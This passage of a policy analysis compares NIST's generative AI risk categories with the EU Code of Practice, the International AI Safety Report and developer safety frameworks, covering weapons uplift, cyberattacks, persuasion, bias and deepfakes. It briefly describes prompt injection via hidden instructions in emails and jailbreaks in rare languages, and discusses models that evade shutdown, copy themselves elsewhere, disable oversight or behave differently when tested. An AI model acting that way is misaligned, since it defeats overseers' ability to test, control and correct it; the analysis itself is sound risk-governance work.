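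These matches are an interpretation of the texts, not an official mapping, and others could reasonably judge some of them differently. The CBRN match with the Code is only partial because the Code also covers accidents, whereas NIST writes about "nefarious" information and malicious actors. A reader who considered accidents a minor addition would call that match full. The match in the last row is probably the weakest. A model's lack of transparency makes it harder for a buyer to vet, but NIST is mainly concerned with third-party datasets and software.

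Of the 48 comparisons, 2 are full matches, 24 are partial matches and 22 show no match. Only three of NIST's categories have any match among the Code's specified risks, but eleven have one among its other examples and sources. The Code therefore mentions nearly everything on NIST's list, but differs from it much more in which risks every developer must assess.

Several entries on the other lists have no NIST category:

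- Among the Code's specified risks: loss of control.
- Among the Code's other examples: major accidents, freedom of expression, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power.
- Among the Code's sources of risk: abilities such as evading human oversight and self-replication, and tendencies such as power-seeking and collusion with other models.
- In the Report: loss of control and labour market impacts.
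- In developers' frameworks: autonomy, automated AI research and misalignment.

### Other ways to map the lists

Most published mappings instead translate every source into one common scheme. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, gathers risks from many taxonomies and re-sorts them by cause and by subject. AIR 2024 is a taxonomy that researchers built from government regulations and company policies.

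A shared scheme treats all the lists evenly and makes any two of them easy to compare. But it adds another vocabulary, and someone has to decide where each original entry belongs in it. The crosswalk above avoids that step by using NIST's categories as its rows, which biases it towards NIST's view of the subject. Loss of control does not appear in any of the twelve rows, so the table needs a reverse list.

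The crosswalk's rule is closer to a method that NIST has described for comparing standards. In a set-theory mapping, one item may equal another, contain it, fall inside it, overlap with it or have no relation to it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses this method to map parts of the Generative AI Profile, such as Govern 1.1 on legal requirements, to a catalogue of controls. A company can use it to see which of its safeguards already meet NIST's suggestions. This differs from the crosswalk, which compares risks, because two organisations could use the same control against different risks.

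### Where the labels mislead

Information Security is the category most likely to mislead someone who compares headings, because NIST uses it for two problems. People can use AI to attack computers, for example by finding software flaws or writing phishing messages, and they can also attack AI systems themselves.

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes input that makes an AI system behave in ways its operator did not intend. The attacker can do this without access to the system by placing instructions in a web page or document that the system later retrieves. NIST reports that security researchers have used this method to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

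The Code treats attacks made with AI as part of cyber offence, a specified risk, and treats weaknesses in the model or in the company's own defences as sources of risk. A separate commitment requires signatories to protect their models.

Under that commitment in the European Commission's text, a signatory must at least defend against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also defend against insiders, which can include AI models under the glossary's definition. The measures include encryption, limits on who can access an unreleased model's parameters, a register of every device that stores them, and isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

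The Code's security commitment is meant to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, so it does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from it. NIST's Information Security category is broader. If a hospital uses an assistant built on a fairly weak model, and an attacker hides instructions in an email that make the assistant reveal patient records, the incident clearly belongs in that category. The Code's commitment would not cover it, because nobody has stolen the model and the weakness lies in the hospital's application. A hospital that treated this category as covered because its supplier had signed the Code would overlook the part of the risk that most concerns it.

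Bengio and colleagues come closest to NIST here. Their section on cyberattacks is mainly about attacks made with AI, but a box covers prompt injection, poisoned databases and compromised suppliers. They consider these attacks particularly serious when an AI system does sensitive work, such as helping to defend an organisation's network.

Matching confabulation across the lists is also misleading, because NIST treats it as a risk and the Code treats it only as a possible source of risk. The European Commission's text also includes "false content" among its examples of risks. A signatory could therefore address confabulation as a source of risk or as a risk, but it would have to show a systemic effect before the Code's testing duties applied.

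A model's tendency to invent facts can make it less dangerous. If someone asks for help with a weapon and the model confidently recommends the wrong materials, the error protects the public. Something like this happened in the laboratory trial described below. Making a model more accurate reduces confabulation, the second risk on NIST's list, but may increase the first, which is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

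### Biological and other weapons

NIST's CBRN category has no minimum level. It covers "eased access" to dangerous information or design abilities, however small the improvement.

The Code's definition of CBRN risk uses the word "significantly". Signatories must assess that risk in any case, so the word affects only the limit on how much help a model may give, which the Code leaves each developer to set.

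Developers use similar language. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identifies a threshold that six Forum members shared, with small variations. A model meets it if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The table condenses the six versions as of May 2025, but Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

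| Company | Who receives the help | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | Expert-level interactive teaching that lets them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Significant help to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources in 2023 |
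| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | No baseline given |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough ability to carry out complex biological and chemical work | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft ("critical" level) | People with low skill | Significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known threat | No baseline given |
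| OpenAI ("high" level) | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |

Developers use the same wording but disagree a good deal about what it means. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer has to use its own judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed years as their baselines, while Amazon and Meta use current tools.

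In 2024, NIST described the help from language models as "minimal assistance". It added that making a weapon would still take expertise, materials and equipment, and that the effect of AI would depend on the main obstacle. A chatbot could help would-be attackers a great deal if they lack information, but it might help much less if they lack practical skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) switched off.

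For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available supplies included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

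Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 people would succeed without AI, about 14 would succeed with it, but the true number might be from 7 to 26. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

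The obstacles seem to have been partly practical. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models gave workable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI placed their first supply orders sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the others.

This largely supports NIST's view that information alone does not make a weapon. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no meaningful help, because only nine people completed the central tasks, and a trial with so few successes could miss even a doubling of the success rate. The participants also worked without colleagues or teachers, and the models they used date from mid-2025. A determined group with some training and a newer model might do better.

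Developers have been more cautious than NIST with uncertain evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The same study can lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the question is what researchers have shown, as NIST asked in 2024, or what developers can rule out, as these companies asked. The trial found no significant improvement in completing the central tasks, which fits the word "minimal", but its upper estimate of 2.62 would make it difficult for a developer to rule out "significant" help from the models tested.

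The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies base such decisions on several kinds of test, since one result will rarely be conclusive. It also notes that good advice may not be enough for someone without a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore sees the shared threshold mainly as a reason for more assessment or stronger safeguards.

In this field, NIST's suggested actions resemble a small frontier safety framework. NIST advises organisations to prepare a test plan and a response policy before they develop highly capable models, and to set minimum standards that a system must meet before release. The test plan covers CBRN and cyber capabilities. NIST gives no figure for either type of capability, so an organisation that wanted one would have to borrow it from the developers or set its own.

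### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the lists differ more over scale. NIST's category covers any lowering of the barriers to hacking, malware or phishing, while the Code's specified risk concerns "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write one convincing phishing email to a small firm's accountant, that falls under NIST's category, but it would fall under the Code's only as part of a much larger attack.

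In 2024, NIST described help with biological weapons as a future possibility, but noted reports that language models could already find some software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Evidence from real attacks has since become much stronger. Bengio and colleagues cite a case from November 2025 in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Some criminals also need less skill than before because they can buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets.

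The evidence that AI lowers the barriers for attackers is stronger than the evidence that it increases the damage they can do. In their review of data theft, Bengio and colleagues conclude that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI, but find it unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own skill. Up to the end of 2025, AI had mostly made existing methods faster or easier to repeat.

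Laboratory tests are an uncertain guide to either effect. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. Most tests also measure separate skills, such as finding a flaw, rather than a whole attack. Bengio and colleagues add that a model may do well when it can read a program's source code but badly when it cannot, as is usual for an outside attacker.

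Other tests may understate what models can do. A model can fail at a step that a human partner would find easy, and outsiders have reportedly gotten stronger cyber performance from some models than the developers had measured before release. A developer that relied on a single score could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

The lists mostly treat attackers as people, which makes the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face hard to place. NIST, however, words its suggested test plan as though the model were the culprit, with a check on whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. This was probably loose drafting, because NIST had just removed most of what it had written about misaligned systems.

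### False content and changed minds

Information Integrity and harmful manipulation approach the problem from different starting points, although they look like the same risk. NIST starts with the content, describing trustworthy information as accurate, clear about uncertainty, explicit about how well it has been checked, and traceable to its source. The risk is that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread material that fails these tests, whether by accident or design.

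The Code's drafters look at the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and nothing in their definition requires the content to be false. A few cases show the difference:

| Case | NIST's Information Integrity | The Code's harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a statistic, and users repeat it in good faith | Yes | No, because nobody is trying to influence anyone |
| A fake photograph of a disaster briefly moves the stock market | Yes | Only if someone used it to sway a large population or important decision-makers |
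| A campaign uses accurate but carefully selected facts to change millions of votes through private chats | Doubtful | Probably, if it distorts what people believe |
| A foreign government floods social media with false stories about an election | Yes | Yes |

A campaign that relies on accurate facts is now plausible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

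The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
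|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

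This goes beyond the evidence in the Report, published four months earlier. Bengio and colleagues found that AI was at least as persuasive as ordinary people and could match experts in writing a fixed text. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whole conversations, which the Code's definition mentions.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage seems to come much more from the amount of information AI can supply than from rhetorical skill.

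Many of NIST's suggested actions on Information Integrity concern provenance, meaning records of where content came from. These records can help to expose a forged photograph, but they would do little against persuasion that relies on a long series of relevant facts, particularly if the facts are true. Bengio and colleagues note that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are as easily deceived as others.

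The Code's approach has its own difficulty, because someone must decide when persuasion becomes distortion, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line. A person who gives to a children's charity after a good conversation has changed their behaviour, but few people would call that harm. Hackenburg and colleagues measured something closer to the capability to persuade, which the Code calls a source of risk. Whether that capability becomes a systemic risk depends on who uses it, for what purpose and on how many people.

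The experiments are also a limited guide to elections. Participants had agreed to a conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes, while a real campaign first has to get people's attention and then compete with opponents. The researchers studied only text, and most of the results concern British policy questions.

Even so, they have shown that a model's persuasive ability can be compared with that of skilled people. A developer could base a measurable tier on such a comparison, such as the point where its model outperforms trained human persuaders under the same conditions. Persuasive ability also seems to increase with a model's size. In an earlier experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 percentage points to its persuasive effect. This helps explain why manipulation could pass the EU's test of being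 specific to the most advanced models, while a forged photograph, which a small free tool can produce, might not.

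## Harms that NIST lists and frontier lists leave out

Nine of NIST's twelve categories have no counterpart among the Code's four specified risks, and most frontier safety frameworks omit them too. Some are common harms, such as bias, and some are diffuse, such as carbon emissions. Others, such as copyright infringement, already have their own laws. An omission matters only if nothing else makes developers look for the harm and act on it, so developers may be addressing more of these harms than the lists include.

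### What applies outside the lists

In the European Commission's text, signatories acknowledge that other EU laws complement the Code's safety chapter. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models are among the most advanced. Data protection law applies to most organisations that handle personal data, including AI developers.

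Developers also deal with everyday harms outside their frontier frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that companies commonly release a new model with a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do, and a system card, or model card, which gives test results. Companies often close the accounts of people who use a model for crime. The August 2025 system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 includes tests for invented facts, flattery and bias as well as for the dangers in the company's Preparedness Framework.

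MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, runs a shared test called AILuminate. Version 1.0, from December 2024, sends a chatbot prompts in twelve hazard categories and grades it by how often its replies are unsafe:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation and other sexual content
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate and defamation
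- privacy and intellectual property
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

This list is closer to NIST's than most frontier frameworks are, but it has no category for biased decisions, emotional dependence, energy use or suppliers. The test examines single written replies, so it is unlikely to detect a harm that builds up over months of conversation.

The table compares the nine categories with these other rules and practices. The last column is a judgement, which the rest of this section explains.

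| NIST category | Other EU rules | Other industry practice | Is the gap real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Property | Copyright chapter of the Code | Usage policies; AILuminate | No, at least for copyright |
| Data Privacy | Data protection law | Usage policies; AILuminate | Small, except for surveillance |
| Environmental Impacts | Duty to document energy use | No common test | Yes, but model testing would not close it |
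| Confabulation | Possible source of systemic risk | System cards | Small |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms | Usage policies; AILuminate | Partly |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Transparency chapter of the Code | System cards | Partly |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination law; AI Act rules on high-risk uses | Some tests in system cards | Yes |
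| Human-AI Configuration | Reports of serious incidents | A few tests of emotional reliance | Yes |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Usage policies; AILuminate | Mostly closed for AI systems in the EU |

### Copyright, privacy and energy

Copyright is the clearest example of a harm that frontier lists leave out but that is covered elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories of the copyright chapter commit to keeping an up-to-date policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must use state-of-the-art technology to identify works whose owners have reserved their rights, which in practice means the owners have opted out of AI training. The chapter does not cover trademarks, trade secrets or plagiarism, which are also in NIST's category, but other laws deal with most of these.

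Data protection law covers much of what NIST lists under privacy, including the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous, so the law may still apply to the finished model.

Inference is harder to regulate. NIST warns that a model can combine scattered facts to infer sensitive information that was not in its training data and that the user never disclosed. Even a wrong inference can hurt the person it concerns, who may never learn of it and so cannot ask for a correction.

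Existing protection is probably weakest against surveillance. Bengio and colleagues name unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that receive less emphasis in companies' frameworks. A capable model could read far more private messages than any team of analysts, and data protection law is unlikely to deter a government that spies on its critics. These are reasonable grounds for treating mass surveillance as a frontier risk, even if ordinary data leaks belong elsewhere.

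The AI Act requires providers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The requirement does not limit consumption. NIST notes that running a model also uses energy, and that generating text takes more than classifying it, so a figure for training alone would miss part of the footprint.

Bengio and colleagues discuss electricity mainly as a possible obstacle to building larger models. They expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts, enough for millions of American homes, and cite a median forecast that AI will account for 7.4% of US electricity consumption by the end of that year. They conclude that power will probably not hold back AI development this decade. The 2026 edition has no section on environmental harm, though these figures could have supported one.

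Frontier lists leave out the environmental harm that NIST includes, but a safety test before release would do little to reduce it. A model's emissions depend heavily on the power stations that supply the data centre and on how many people use the model. Energy policy can address both more directly than a model evaluation can.

### Errors, hateful content and suppliers

Developers have a commercial reason to reduce confabulation, because customers complain when a chatbot invents a court case. They have less reason to reduce harms that fall on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues point out that many AI-related harms are of this kind, while legal liability remains unclear.

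The commercial incentive to reduce false answers works only if customers notice them. NIST warns that a model may invent citations or reasoning that appear to support a false answer, which makes the error harder to catch. Still, this gap is small, because the Code lists confabulation as a possible source of risk and system cards regularly cover it.

Developers also test for hateful and violent content, but with uneven results. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in its training data. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused the most dangerous suicide-related questions and answered the safest ones, but differed on those in between, such as how to buy a gun easily in the United States. A usage policy would not settle such cases, because the person asking may be in distress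 rather than trying to break a rule.

The transparency chapter covers part of NIST's value chain category. Its signatories document their models and give relevant information to firms that build products on them, according to the Future of Life Institute. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

This helps a hospital's software supplier understand the model it has bought. It does less for a company that relies on an unvetted third-party dataset or plug-in. NIST gives the example of label errors in widely used test datasets, which can mislead a buyer who chooses a model by its scores on them. When a system combines components from many firms, it may also be hard to tell which one caused a fault.

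### Bias and homogenization

Biased decisions often harm people who are not the developer's customers. For example, an applicant can miss out on a job because the employer bought a model that undervalues their CV. The employer may never notice the mistake, because it does not see how rejected applicants would have performed.

EU discrimination law already applies to the employer. The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed them. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date, with a later date for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities. The chairs who drafted the Code suggested that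 other laws were better suited to addressing this risk, but some of those laws will not fully apply for years.

Homogenization receives even less attention. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is one in five.

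Each employer has an error rate of 20% in both cases, so the difference is visible only by comparing decisions across employers. Neither AILuminate nor the usual bias tests in system cards make that comparison, and developers' frameworks do not mention the problem. NIST does suggest that organisations consider special risk levels for this "algorithmic monoculture".

Testing the underlying model for bias could still close part of this gap, because the bias may originate there and spread to every product built on the model. But such a test could not show how much weight an employer gives the model's advice or whether anyone reviews the rejections.

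### Human-AI Configuration and human autonomy

The Report's section on human autonomy is the closest match for Human-AI Configuration, and the Code includes public mental health among its examples of risks. These three topics overlap, but none fully covers the other two.

| Problem | NIST: Human-AI Configuration | The Report: human autonomy | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a system too much | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as inappropriate use (source) |
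| Avoiding a useful system without good reason | Yes | No | No |
| Treating a system as human | Yes | Partly, in its discussion of AI companions | No |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | Yes | Public mental health |
| Loss of skills | No | Yes | No |
| Delusions or other crises during chatbot use | Partly, as psychological harm | Yes | Public mental health |

NIST lists avoiding a useful system as a risk, which is unusual because the harm comes from using AI too little. NIST reasons that experts who distrust AI may deprive themselves or others of its benefits. The Report starts instead from people's ability to think and choose for themselves, which is probably why it includes the loss of skills.

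Bengio and colleagues cite experimental evidence of excessive trust in AI. In one trial, 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. About 0.07% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with a crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused any of these crises, since vulnerable people may simply use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and specialist chatbots can modestly improve the management of depression.

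Developers have begun to test for some of these harms. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. This is a useful step, but other companies are not required to do the same.

The Code applies the same test to public mental health as to any other candidate risk. A provider could argue that people also become attached to companion apps built on less advanced models, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones. A regulator could reply that newer models make dependence more likely because they remember more and persuade better, but there is little long-term evidence for either argument.

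The European Commission's text requires a signatory to report serious harm involving its model, whatever the signatory decided about the risk. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. Incident reports can reveal a pattern, but only after people have been harmed.

### Following one image through the four sources

In the earlier example, a pupil uses an AI tool to undress a classmate in a photograph and shares the picture. NIST places this under abusive content and advises organisations to set up policies and mechanisms to prevent such images. It notes that services producing these images have moved from niche forums to "mainstream, automated, and scaled online businesses". NIST's advice is voluntary, and people who profit from nudification apps have little reason to follow it.

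The Report by Bengio and colleagues cites estimates that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 15% of adults in the UK have seen deepfake pornographic images. The images overwhelmingly target women and girls. Labels are a poor remedy because even a perfect label would not undo the victim's humiliation, and many people miss fakes even when warned. In one study, warnings raised people's success at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%.

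Developers' frameworks barely address pornographic depictions of real people, and only Cohere's mentions a related harm, child sexual exploitation. Usage policies do cover such depictions, but these policies depend on enforcement. xAI's policy already prohibited them before the Grok scandal. AILuminate would not have detected the problem either, because its first version grades text rather than images.

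The Code could impose much stricter duties, but the case might drop out partway through the procedure:

1. **Listing candidate risks.** The case passes, because the European Commission's text names both child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples.
2. **Testing for high-impact capabilities.** The case may fail here. Small, free tools can already make such images, so a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.
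3. **Testing for impact and spread.** The case would have a good chance of passing, since the images affect fundamental rights and one model can supply many apps.
4. **Weighing the contributing characteristics.** The harm comes quickly, is hard to reverse and lets a few people do disproportionate damage. These points support inclusion but cannot make up for a failure at the second step.

The provider's argument at the second step is partly persuasive. If the simple tools stayed online, extra tests on the newest models would not protect the classmate. But the risk could count as "specific" on a looser reading, because a frontier model makes it worse. Bengio and colleagues report that realism has improved significantly, and that AI tools can now place a person in explicit videos as well as still images. A popular assistant also makes this ability available to people who would never search for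 a nudification app.

The provider would have to test how easily users could get around its safeguards only if the risk stayed on the list. xAI had signed the safety chapter before the scandal, but signing did not prevent it. The public cannot tell whether xAI identified the risk and judged it acceptable, or removed it from the list at an earlier step.

The EU's new ban applies to AI systems regardless of the size of the model inside them, so it doesn't depend on the capability test. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the ban covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

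The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and those where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The second group matters for general-purpose assistants such as Grok, which are not sold as nudification tools. The word "reproducible" presumably protects a provider whose safeguards failed once under an unusual attack. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown.

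The ban applies to deployers as well as providers, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore would not cover the pupil, who would instead be subject to school discipline and national criminal law. It may also not cover a company that supplies only a model, not a finished system. A tool that people have already downloaded will keep working after its provider leaves the EU market.

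### The case for a short list

Careful testing takes time and expertise. The European Commission's text describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, with specialists who know both the model and the danger. Adding all nine missing categories would take at least another 180 business days, although teams could work in parallel. Independent evaluators would also have to examine most of the same risks, and a shortage of qualified people could lead to shallow checks on everything.

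Some harms are also easier to repair than others. A court can compensate someone who lost a job through a biased decision, and a company can correct the model, but nobody can recall a virus after it has spread. If a developer has time for only one more month of testing, checking whether the model helps people make biological weapons could prevent a harm that no later remedy would fix.

A short list also makes sense because model developers can assess only some risks before release. They can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they cannot know how a bank will combine the model with its own data and staff. The bank is better placed to test for discrimination, and the law can hold it responsible.

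NIST lists twelve risks but seems to reserve one of its strongest measures for a few of them. It advises organisations to plan how they would halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, and tags this action with only three categories: CBRN, information security and information integrity. These are also the three categories that match risks specified in the Code. This overlap is striking, although the tags may reflect the working group's interests more than a considered ranking.

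### The case for a longer list

The opposing argument is that people already suffer well-documented harms that developers can leave to voluntary policies, while the strictest duties apply to some dangers that may never materialise. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A company can also rewrite its usage policy at any time.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 100,000 people has an expected toll of 100 injuries, the same as a harm that is certain to injure 100. There are good reasons to give the larger disaster extra weight, such as the risk that hospitals could not cope, but they do not justify ignoring the certain harm.

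Smaller harms can also be irreversible, so if irreversibility is the criterion, it should apply to individuals as well as to societies. A victim can rarely remove every copy of an intimate image, and a person's death after a chatbot encouraged their delusions cannot be undone.

Other laws are also an unreliable substitute. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules on biased systems, although it quickly closed another gap by banning intimate images. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025, and Cuatrecasas traces it to the Council's negotiating position of March 2026 and a parallel addition by the European Parliament. Legislators added it only after a very public scandal. Homogenization is unlikely to cause such a scandal, because its victims do not know that the same model rejected them everywhere.

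Scarce testing capacity is a strong argument against treating every harm the same, but a weaker one against listing more harms. Under the European Commission's text, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and signatories already run "lighter-touch" automated evaluations during development. Developers could use similar checks for bias and emotional dependence, publish the results, and investigate further if a new model did noticeably worse than the last. This would take far fewer resources than a full evaluation for each risk, and it would give employers and regulators evidence they cannot easily collect themselves.

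## Risks that frontier lists name and NIST leaves out

Bias and intimate images already hurt people, so people mostly disagree about who should act on them. For other risks, they disagree about whether a list should include a harm before anyone has observed it. NIST's list has no category for five subjects that other lists or frameworks include: loss of control, automated AI research, deception during testing, effects on jobs, and concentration of power.

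### What the Profile includes without naming it

The Generative AI Profile contains passages that come close to each of the five, mostly in its suggested actions and appendix.

| Subject | Nearest passages in the Profile | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Plans to halt development, ways to deactivate a system, and criteria for doing so | A system that evades or resists being shut down |
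| Automated AI research | Use of AI to help red-team other AI systems | AI that designs or speeds up the development of new AI |
| Deception during testing | Trials in realistic settings, which may reveal problems that laboratory tests miss | A model that recognises a test and behaves differently |
| Jobs | An example of a wide-reaching risk, with a footnote on the lack of studies | Any action on job losses |
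| Concentration of power | Heavy reuse of a few foundation models; dependence on suppliers | The power of whoever controls those models |

The passages on shutting systems down are the most substantial. NIST advises organisations to make sure they can deactivate a generative AI system, to set criteria for doing so, and to decide who must be told about an incident that meets those criteria. It also suggests telling users why a system was deactivated and what they can use instead.

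These steps depend on the system stopping when its operator switches it off. A bank whose chatbot gives bad advice could follow all of them, but a developer whose agent had copied itself to someone else's server would first have to find the copies, and NIST offers no advice on how to do that.

NIST mentions "autonomous agents" once, in a list of security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft. It doesn't say whether these agents are attackers, targets or the organisation's own software.

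NIST cut material on misalignment and deception after the April 2024 draft, but a few traces remain. In an appendix, NIST says that policies on acceptable use can reduce risks from "misalignment between systems and users". The reference list still includes a survey of AI deception. Under Confabulation, NIST warns that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and it calls the deception of people by such models an emerging area of study. All of this concerns users, and none of it covers a model that misleads the people testing it.

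An organisation could still add the missing risks itself. NIST recommends setting up a process to identify emergent risks with outside help, and keeping a record of risks that nobody can yet measure. It also suggests reconsidering how much risk to accept where "large-scale risks could occur". A developer could add loss of control to its own list under any of these actions, but little in them would prompt it to do so unless it was already careful.

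### The case for waiting for evidence

The evidence test spares NIST from defining risks that nobody yet understands. It also limits the list, which could otherwise grow to include every harm that people can imagine a future AI system causing.

Evidence also lets a company check whether a safeguard works. For example, it can count invented citations before and after a change meant to reduce them. It has no past cases to count when it tries to prevent a future system from seizing control, so it may spend heavily on a measure that does nothing.

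NIST also advises organisations not to extrapolate a system's abilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments", and cites professional licensing exams as a poor guide. A model that passes a medical exam may still do badly with patients. The same caution should apply to alarming results. A model that disables an oversight mechanism in a scenario that researchers designed to provoke that behaviour may never do so in ordinary use.

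Past harm is a poor guide to rare disasters, which weakens this position. NIST itself defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a danger can be serious even if it has never occurred. A nuclear power station's listed risks would include a meltdown even if one had never happened. However, engineers can calculate how a reactor might fail with far more confidence than anyone can predict the behaviour of an AI system that does not exist yet.

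### The case for precaution

Under the precautionary principle, signatories of the Code instead extrapolate from current trends when they look for systemic risks.

The best argument for this is that waiting for evidence may leave too little time to develop a safeguard. If a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and the first clear evidence of a danger appears six months before it causes serious harm, a developer that waits for the evidence will finish a year too late. A developer that acts on a forecast may finish in time, or may waste 18 months of work if the forecast is wrong. Precaution makes sense if the harm would be much worse than the wasted work, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

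Deception strengthens the argument, because an evidence test works poorly when a model can hide the evidence. Measuring a data centre's emissions doesn't change them, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. Good results would therefore be less reassuring the more capable the model was.

The European Commission's text of the Code does require a signatory to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind its estimate of when it will exceed the highest risk tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers. If a company estimates a 20% chance of reaching a tier by the end of next year and a 60% chance by a year later, regulators can compare that with what happens, which they can't do with a warning that the danger may come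 "soon".

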